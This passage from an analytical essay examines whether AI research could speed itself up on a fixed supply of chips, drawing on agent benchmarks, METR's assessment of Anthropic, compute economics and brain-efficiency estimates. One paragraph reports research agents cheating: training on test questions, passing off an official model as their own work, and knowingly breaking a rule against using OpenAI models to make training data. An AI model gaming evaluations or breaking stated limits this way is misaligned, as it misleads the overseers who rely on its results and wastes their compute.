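The agents tripled the starting score, but much of that gain was easy to get. Small models often fail such tests because they give answers in the wrong format, and showing them a few examples fixes most of that without training. The best agent scored only about five points higher than this method.

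Some agents trained models that beat the developers' official versions on a single test. One agent trained Google's Gemma model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. The developers used thousands of chip-hours, but they were building a model for many tasks, while the agent had to train its model for only one.

A shortage of chips doesn't seem to have held the agents back. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth hour. Nearly all of them relied on the simplest training method, showing the model good answers to copy. Better agents may do much more with the same chip. Scores rose from 9.9 per cent for a model released in September 2025 to 23.2 per cent within about six months, and developers have released several stronger generations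 since.

The agents also cheated. A separate AI judge checked each run, and Rank and colleagues gave the untrained model's score to any run that broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, was also flagged most often, in 12 of 84 runs. Some agents trained on the test questions, and one submitted the official version of a model as its own work. Another noted that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's models to make training data, then did so about four and a half hours later. In a self-improvement loop, such cheating could make measured gains much larger than real ones, and each false gain would waste scarce compute.

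The costs give a rough idea of how an automated lab might divide its chips between running the agent and running its experiments. For Claude Opus 4.6, all 28 tasks cost about $600 to $750 in agent fees and up to $840 for the chips used in experiments. The agent therefore cost nearly as much as the experiments, although its fees include the AI company's profit.

### Better researchers with the same chips

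Agents have also entered a version of the nanoGPT contest where the goal is to train the model in as few steps as possible. The rules let them change the optimiser and some settings, but not the model's design. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May, using roughly 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

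People soon cut the record to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect, a company that runs computing infrastructure for AI, then set the agents a harder test, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It gave 18 models a well-tuned but older starting point of 3,290 steps and took away internet access so they couldn't copy the records. Each run used eight H200 chips and lasted up to about eight days.

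| Model | Best result after 24 hours (steps) | Best result overall (steps) | Length of run (days) | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 | 12% |

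Fable 5 needed one day to close the first 41 per cent of the gap and nearly eight more days to close another 41 per cent. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. All the winning changes resembled published ones. The models had no internet access, but they could have learned about the published changes in training.

The most important result for the compute bottleneck is that Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments. Most of the agents thought of similar ideas, but the best ones learned more from each test. Weaker agents gave up on an idea after one unlucky run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests, and retried failed ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. Some worked out that they could compare two recipes more precisely, without using more computing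 power, by starting both from the same random numbers.

So better researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experimental compute, as Davidson argued, but these results don't show how far. The best agents still used well over a thousand chip-hours on a tiny model. Estimating σ, the elasticity of substitution, would require giving the same agents different numbers of chips, which nobody did. The results are also noisy, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the promising ones.

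In both sets of experiments, the agents were improving small models that can't do research themselves. A full test of recursive self-improvement would have the improved model carry out the next round of improvement.

### Developers with fewer chips

Chinese AI companies provide a test on a much larger scale, because US export controls restrict which chips they can buy. Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their main example. DeepSeek trained it in about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in about 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, and Sanderson and colleagues judge Llama no better than DeepSeek-V3 and perhaps worse.

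Using an eleventh of the chip-hours on worse chips is impressive, but it doesn't mean that scarcity made the algorithms 11 times better. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word, while Llama uses its whole network. Meta had plenty of chips, so it had less reason to avoid a design that needs more computing power. The 2.8 million hours also exclude DeepSeek's experiments before the final run.

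DeepSeek also used a lot of compute in absolute terms. If each chip did 300 trillion useful operations a second, the run took about 3×10²⁴ operations, more than 200 times the 2023 level in Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. DeepSeek could therefore use methods that help mainly at large scale. Its chief executive still complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money, so chips evidently still mattered to the company despite its better software.

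Prime Intellect's more recent results are mixed. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but worse than Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind, though its run was much shorter. Companies working under the same export controls can evidently get different results. One contest can't show how much of the difference comes from chips.

It is even harder to say what any of these companies could have done alone, because they can read research by people with more chips. The transformer came from Google, for example, and the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimiser invented by a contestant in the nanoGPT speedrun. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation), which passes on some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. A developer that rents chips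 abroad has more compute than its own chips provide.

Companies with few chips are therefore better evidence about catching up than about pushing ahead. They show that a developer with fewer chips can stay fairly close to a leader with more. But if nobody's stock of chips were growing, the leader would have no one ahead of it to learn from.

### From small models to large ones

Muon is also the best evidence for trusting small experiments. Its inventor developed it on a model with 124 million parameters, and it worked on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion. Going by METR's account, none of the contest's other 76 records has led to a comparable success, though large developers may use some of the ideas without announcing it.

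Other evidence is mixed on whether small experiments predict what works at larger scales. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was visible in small models and far bigger in large ones. Anyone who tried Sanderson and colleagues' compute-dependent methods only on the smaller model would have thought they failed. Careful data selection, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones.

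Testing everything at large scale would be extremely expensive. Prime Intellect's agents used about 1.4 chip-hours per run in their two weeks of work. A model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, would need 10,000 times as much compute per run. The compute used for 10,000 experiments would be enough for only one, on a model of about 12 billion parameters, which is still small by the standards of leading developers.

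Automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would therefore depend heavily on small tests. Researchers could cheaply check how reliable such tests are by using the nanoGPT contest, because the code for every record is public. They could train each recipe at several larger sizes and see which savings grow, which stay the same and which disappear.

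## Observation inside AI companies

Leading AI companies come closer to a full self-improvement loop than any of these experiments, because their models help build their own successors. For most of the past few years, outsiders had only the companies' statements about how much this speeds up research. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

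The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

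The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress are too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

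Adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace.

The figures cover only well-specified tasks that benchmarks can score. Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

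Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI's contribution doubles the speed of progress. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version of that document that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

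### Causes and bottlenecks

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, and thinks that other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of the acceleration must therefore come from people who get more done with AI's help.

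Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. This finding describes a company that expects to have many more chips in a year, so it isn't strong evidence against the compute bottleneck. A company can be free of bottlenecks because it needs few experiments or because it has enough chips to run all the experiments it needs.

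Readers can't check which of these is true, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. It had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, since a list of Anthropic's best algorithms would help its competitors. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 per cent figure, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

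### Code written and work led by AI

Most of the measures that AI companies publish about themselves concern how research is done rather than how quickly models improve. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. It added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure doesn't account for the quality of the code.

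Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what an eightfold increase in code implies about researchers' productivity. He finds that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled productivity in every economic model he considered. Some of his colleagues disagree. Research output can grow much less than the amount of code. For example, suppose output depends equally on code and on everything else researchers do, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half the code they now write is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold and output has only doubled.

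Even a real increase in the amount of code doesn't show that AI is improving itself. A model trained with more compute will usually write more and better code, so the amount can rise because the company bought chips, whether or not the code leads to better models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimates how much research and development AI leads. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of it under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. The estimate measures AI's share of the work, and a large share can bring only a small gain in speed. If Claude took over 26 per cent of a fixed list of tasks and people spent no time on them, people could finish the list about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's share consisted of extra tasks that nobody would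 otherwise have done, people would finish the original list no faster.

OpenAI gives a similar account in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as coding and experiments have, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

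The number of experiments is a better measure of progress than the number of lines of code, since researchers learn from experiments. But experiments also need chips, so when a company runs more experiments, its researchers may have become faster at setting them up, or they may have been given more compute, and probably both. In November OpenAI published a follow-up that separately tracks its use of agents, its experiments and its own version of the capabilities index, which is better than relying on any one of them.

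### Faster researchers and faster progress

To compare these measures with METR's estimate, we need to know how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Ryan Greenblatt examined this question in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, after Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview.

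Greenblatt defines "four times as productive" strictly, to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking, reading and attending meetings. This speedup is worth much more than having four times as many employees, who would get in one another's way. It is also worth more than having AI do three quarters of the work, because much of that work may have little value.

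He then assumes that

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

where research compute is mostly the experimental compute used to test ideas. This is the σ = 1 case of the production function described earlier, with slightly unequal weights. If researchers work four times as fast and research compute stays on its old trend, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, so AI progress as a whole becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

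The weights for compute and labour are guesses. In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt estimated, partly from asking people, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. A threefold slowdown would give compute a weight of about 0.48. His later figure of 0.45 lies between the two. Nobody has tested the estimate by cutting a leading lab's compute by nine tenths, and Greenblatt thinks labour weights of 0.7 or 0.3 are also somewhat plausible.

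The table shows how much difference this makes. The last column gives a threshold for r, the returns to research effort. Above that threshold, progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, assuming better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need.

| Weight on labour | Pace of AI progress if researchers work 4 times as fast | Speed-up of researchers needed to double the pace | r needed for acceleration on fixed chips |
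|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times | 1.4 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times | 3.3 |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r, when they counted both staff and compute, was about 0.96, which falls short in every row.

Greenblatt didn't believe the fourfold figure. He guessed, with low confidence, that the figure for Anthropic's researchers at the time was about 1.55 times. Staff surveys are poor evidence either way. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also noted that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

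### Extra compute for extra ideas

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but research compute is a separate input. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic probably expanded its research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. He also argues that METR's 80 per cent figure counts both the added compute and the higher productivity as AI's contribution.

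His argument uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. They have K times as many ideas ready to test, so each additional chip for experiments brings more progress than before. A company should keep adding chips until the progress from one more is no longer worth the chip's cost. If the value of progress and the price of compute stay the same, the company reaches that point when its research compute has also grown by a factor of K.

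Software progress then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Measured in doublings, labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain and compute supplies 45 per cent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's article, applies this split to METR's 80 per cent, attributing 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help to researchers and 36 per cent to compute. Other causes account for the remaining 20 per cent.

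The interviews in METR's assessment give this some support. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and others described trying many more ideas at once. Testing ten ideas instead of one takes more compute, unless each test is much smaller.

Tadepalli considers several ways in which AI could get more of the credit. One is that compute might become more expensive as a company adds more, because the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from paying customers. The higher price would lead it to add less. But for AI to get 80 per cent of the credit it shares with compute, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, even a fourfold rise per doubling would leave AI with less than 75 per cent.

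Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips to research. AI would account for the same 80 per cent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions a leading lab makes.

A higher weight on labour would strengthen METR's case. AI's share would be 56 per cent with Greenblatt's upper weight of 0.7 and 24 per cent with the lower weight of 0.3. Tadepalli replies that AI companies spend more on research compute than on research staff. If they divide their money sensibly, this suggests that labour's weight is below 0.5.

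The argument is convincing about incentives, but the extra compute is inferred rather than measured. Anthropic may have been unable to get enough chips, or may have needed them for customers. METR could also still be right in one sense. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made researchers more productive, then AI caused the whole gain, including the part that came through the chips.

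Estimating growth without new hardware, though, requires separating the effects of labour and research compute. Suppose software progress at Anthropic became 2.5 times as fast, enough to double overall AI progress on Greenblatt's figures. If the company had expanded research compute in step with labour, AI would have needed to make researchers only 2.5 times as productive. If research compute had stayed on its old trend, the same productivity gain would have made software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

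### If the acceleration compounds

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) draws a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's findings. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Like Greenblatt, she starts by reasoning that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress by improving software alone, software must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, she uses two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Researchers must therefore be working four to nine times as fast.

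Cotra adds that a faster pace uses up the easy ideas faster. Hiring and growing compute made up for this at the old pace but can't at the new one, so AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the new pace steady. She thinks the speed-up from AI might need to be about tenfold after several months. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of around twelvefold, which fits her estimate, though such reports have the same weaknesses as the surveys.

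If better AI makes researchers faster still, they will build better AI sooner. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year, but that result depends on the acceleration compounding.

METR's estimate doesn't show whether the pace of progress is still rising. It compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, and a single step up to a new steady pace would produce the same factor of 1.9 as a pace that is still climbing. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one, and doubles again after each amount of progress that used to take two years. Progress that used to take eight years would then come in four equal stages lasting 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or less than two years in all. At a steady double pace, it would take four years.

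Cotra's tenfold figure also assumes that research compute didn't rise above its old trend. If Tadepalli is right that compute rose in step with labour, a speed-up of two to three times, rather than four to nine, would have been enough to start the acceleration. Researchers would still have needed more help later, as ideas got harder to find, but AI would have been doing much less of the work than Cotra supposes. The next doubling of the pace would then depend more on whether Anthropic could keep adding chips.

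### Diminishing returns and lost gains

Sceptics saw a weaker loop over much of the same period. In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI, and expected very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argued that impressive gains in code and test scores lead to much smaller gains in real research. Companies had also needed exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace of progress, and he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

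METR's report, published less than six weeks later, is the best answer to Naam's last point. It included unreleased models that he couldn't have seen, which make it hard to argue that nothing has changed at Anthropic. It answers his other points less well. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is much less striking than 1.9, and Naam would expect faster progress at a company that is using far more resources. Cotra also shares his premise that AI has to keep getting better just to maintain the pace.

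They disagree largely about how much AI helps researchers now. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15 per cent gain in research productivity per index point. Greenblatt's guess of a 1.55-fold speed-up, spread over the 16 points they considered, comes to less than 3 per cent per point. That would make the loop about five times too weak, at the lower end of Naam's range. A tenfold speed-up over the same 16 points would come to about 15 per cent per point, almost exactly the threshold. The models behind Cotra's figure are newer and have presumably gained more points, which would make the gain per point somewhat smaller. Estimates of AI's help that differ by a factor of six therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong.

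In March, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a different objection in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He argues that recursive self-improvement can run away only if the loop is closed, each round brings larger gains than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects losses in every round. As a company adds agents and compute, more of the agents' work repeats what others have done. The models also become more complicated and harder to improve, an effect that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake".

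Lambert's main example is that AI research agents work best when they have one number to improve. A lower error in predicting text doesn't always make a model more useful to people. The best human researchers make many ideas work together and improve one ability without damaging the others. In post-training, he says, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. The agents in *PostTrainBench* avoided this difficulty because each had to train its model for only one test.

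One could reply to Lambert that AI doesn't have to combine ideas well as long as people can. Anthropic's researchers seem to work this way, with AI writing the code and running the tests while people choose among the results. METR's estimate suggests that this arrangement has already sped up progress a good deal. But people would remain the bottleneck, and the estimate covers the well-specified tasks on which Lambert already expected AI to do well. He also predicted at least a year of rapid progress, followed by a trend closer to linear than exponential. One year at double the old pace is consistent with a steeper straight line. Two or three further increases in pace, especially on tasks with no simple score, would be much harder for him to explain.

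### Progress while the chips kept coming

All of these measurements come from companies that were rapidly buying or renting more compute. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, both companies have been expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole.

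Growth this fast doesn't explain the acceleration by itself, because spending was also rising quickly before October 2025. It still matters, because training compute could have grown a great deal even though METR found that it didn't grow faster than before. By Greenblatt's figures, growth in training compute accounts for about a third of normal progress. The rest depends partly on experiments, and companies had more compute for those every month.

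Better models also bring in revenue that buys more compute, which Benjamin Todd describes as a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. A company growing this fast can easily look as if it is improving itself through software when a large part of the feedback loop depends on its revenue and its suppliers.

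More detailed records could settle part of the argument. If Anthropic published its research compute for each month since early 2024, outsiders could see whether it rose above trend when AI began to speed up its staff. A sharp rise would support Tadepalli. If compute stayed on trend, AI must have made researchers much faster than he supposes, and Cotra's figures would look more plausible. Anthropic has started to report how it allocates compute, a step in this direction. But it dropped a planned check by METR of how its compute was split between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion.

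The records still couldn't show what would have happened if Anthropic's supply of chips had stopped growing in October 2025. The company could have moved some compute from its customers to its researchers, but only once, and its largest training runs would soon have stopped growing. AI might have found ways to save enough compute on experiments to keep research moving at the same pace, or researchers might have had much more good code than they had compute to run.

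## How far software could go on the same chips

AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips and still end soon, because there is a limit to what any software can get out of them. This limit, called the software ceiling, is the most capable AI that a given stock of hardware could run with the best possible software. Nobody knows where the ceiling is, but it must exist. Forethought points out that no program will ever make a basic calculator think as well as a top human expert.

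The speed of a software explosion depends on r, the returns to research effort, while its size depends on how much software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 30 days and r stays the same until software reaches the ceiling. If r is 3 but the best possible software is only 32 times better than today's, the explosion takes about 73 days. If r is 1.1 and the best possible software is a million times better, it takes about a year, but the total improvement is more than 30,000 times as large.

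### Wasted capacity in ordinary code

Most programs use very little of what their hardware can do. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that better software could keep making computers faster after transistors stop shrinking. In their best-known example, they sped up the multiplication of two large matrices (tables of numbers) many thousandfold on one machine. Tao Schardl, a co-author, teaches a version of this example at MIT, and his *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) lists the steps for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

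| Version | What changes | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Starting point | 21,042 | |
| Java | Faster programming language | 2,387 | 8.8-fold |
| C | Language closer to the hardware | 1,156 | 2.1-fold |
| Reordered loops | The program reads numbers in the order they sit in memory | 178 | 6.5-fold |
| Compiler settings | The compiler produces faster code | 55 | 3.3-fold |
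| Parallel loops | All the processor's cores work at once | 3.04 | 18-fold |
| Divide and conquer | The program works on blocks that fit into fast memory | 1.30 | 2.3-fold |
| Automatic vector instructions | One instruction handles several numbers | 0.70 | 1.9-fold |
| Hand-written vector instructions | The programmer chooses those instructions | 0.39 | 1.8-fold |

The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first, though both do the same number of additions and multiplications, about 137 billion. The first version, written in Python, used less than 0.001 per cent of the processor's peak speed, and the last used 42 per cent. Further tuning could therefore make the last version at most 2.4 times as fast, unless someone found a method that needed fewer calculations.

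Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which developers usually do with libraries that specialists have already tuned. Intel's library took 0.41 seconds in the same test, so a programmer who used it from the start would have had almost no speed left to gain.

New hardware restores some of the room for software gains. The divide-and-conquer code reached 12.6 per cent of peak speed on the old machine but only 2.7 per cent on a newer Intel machine, where hand tuning raised it to 58 per cent. Engineers at AI companies do this kind of tuning for every new generation of chips. If no new chips arrived, they would eventually run out of improvements to make.

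Steven Byrnes makes the same point about language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time, and a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses that tuning could make a crude first version of a training program 20 times as efficient, and a version that engineers had already spent months improving perhaps three times as efficient. He researches AI safety and says he has no experience of training language models, but the limits are simple arithmetic. If a training run uses 8-bit numbers and 40 per cent of its chips' peak speed, full use of the chips would make it 2.5 times as efficient. One-bit numbers could multiply that by at most 8, for a total of 20, though they would probably make the model worse.

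An automated lab would also run plenty of ordinary code, such as test suites and programs that sort data. AI could speed some of it up enormously, though *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* warns that such gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". As with AlphaEvolve, the total savings can't exceed the share of the lab's compute that this code uses.

Any much larger gain has to come from algorithms that learn or think with fewer calculations. In small-scale tests, Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a small part of the historical gain, so the record on fixed chips isn't encouraging. But that record covers only methods people have already found, and the human brain may use better ones.

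### The brain and a chip

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power a program would need to do everything a brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, giving most weight to counting the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 calculations per signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second.

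Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build one but not the smallest number that would work.

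The speed of Nvidia's H100 chip is close to Carlsmith's middle figure.

| | Human brain | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | about 10¹⁵ |
| Memory | roughly 10 to 125 terabytes | 0.08 terabytes |
| Power | about 20 watts | up to 700 watts |

Newer chips are faster and have more memory, but they use more power. If the brain does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it does about 35 times as many per watt as the H100. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain, it does between a third as many and 3,500 times as many.

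The memory figures, from two essays by the engineer Jacob Cannell, imply that a brain-sized network would fill between 125 and 1,600 H100s. This requirement matters less for a company with many chips than for someone with one, because all copies of a network can share the same stored connections. 1,000 chips holding one network could therefore run about 1,000 copies of it at once. At that rate, OpenAI's chips, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, could run about 1.7 million brain-sized minds at human speed. Chan and colleagues' estimate for a leading developer is about as high: at least millions of expert researchers, given the computation AI needs today. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, existing AI may therefore need little more computation to run than a brain.

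The gap in learning looks much larger. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second does about 10²⁴ while growing up and training for a career. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 500 times as many to train Grok 4 in 2025. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, a leading training run in late 2026 uses about 5,000 times as many as the brain. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since models learn about far more subjects than any one person does.

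The least certain step is deciding how much of a neuron's behaviour a program has to reproduce. Researchers know the number of synapses to within a factor of about ten, but they can't reliably measure how a neuron in a living, active brain turns its inputs into outputs. Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of a hundred for the calculations per signal, while scaling up one detailed model of a neuron would give 10²¹ calculations a second for the whole brain. If that model were right, a human lifetime would take 10³⁰ calculations, and today's AI training would already be far more efficient than the brain's.

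### Byrnes's gaming chip

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core which today's language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome, and people with the same cortex design that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes expects that once researchers discover how this algorithm works, human-level AI running at human speed will need about one consumer gaming chip, for both training and use.

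Byrnes puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. The largest published runs that year used about 2.5×10²⁴ calculations, so a thousandth is 2.5×10²¹. That is 400 times less than a brain does in a human lifetime by Carlsmith's middle estimate, and four times less than at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. A gaming chip doing 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about ten months, so finishing in the roughly two weeks Byrnes expects would take around 20 chips. His argument also requires the whole mind to fit into a few tens of gigabytes, hundreds of times less than even the lower estimate of the brain's memory.

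All of this remains possible, because Carlsmith's figures aren't minimums and a program may not need to store information about every synapse. But Byrnes's argument requires an algorithm considerably better than the brain's, and the brain is his only evidence that such an algorithm exists.

He also expects the path from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence to take at most two years and 0 to 30 person-years of research. In his scenario the jump comes from the discovery itself, and recursive self-improvement only shortens an already short period. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that developers would probably get a new method working first on a huge cluster, so someone would have AI that could do much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. That seems likely, because the first version of an algorithm is rarely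 its most efficient one, and companies with large clusters could use even an inefficient version.

Byrnes expects people to discover the algorithm, with language models as no more than useful tools. Claude already does a growing share of Anthropic's research, which makes this less convincing. If AIs did look for the algorithm, a shortage of experimental compute would hardly slow them down, since an algorithm that trains on 20 gaming chips takes little compute to test.

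### Cannell's efficient brain

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. Carlsmith calculates that under this limit, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do at most about 7×10²¹ ordinary calculations a second, roughly seven million times his middle estimate for the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used a similar gap to argue that machines could be vastly more efficient than brains. Cannell, by contrast, argues that the brain leaves little room for improvement.

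Cannell (2022) argues in *Brain Efficiency* that this comparison uses the wrong minimum. A switch operating at that minimum gives the wrong answer half the time, and reliable switches need more energy. Sending signals along the brain's wiring also uses energy at every step, and a synapse doing the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 charged particles. After accounting for these energy needs, Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for its size.

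Others dispute Cannell's physics. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a direct reply to him. In interviews Open Philanthropy published in 2020, before Cannell's essay, two physicists also expected a large gap between the brain and those limits. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near the Landauer limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*). David Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*).

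The dispute over energy limits hardly matters for a fixed stock of chips. Those limits restrict how much better the next chips can be, while the limit on software gains depends on how well programs can use the existing ones. A commenter on Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* objected that a sudden jump would begin with algorithms as capable as the brain's, not with hardware as efficient. The essay itself says that it doesn't directly address software efficiency.

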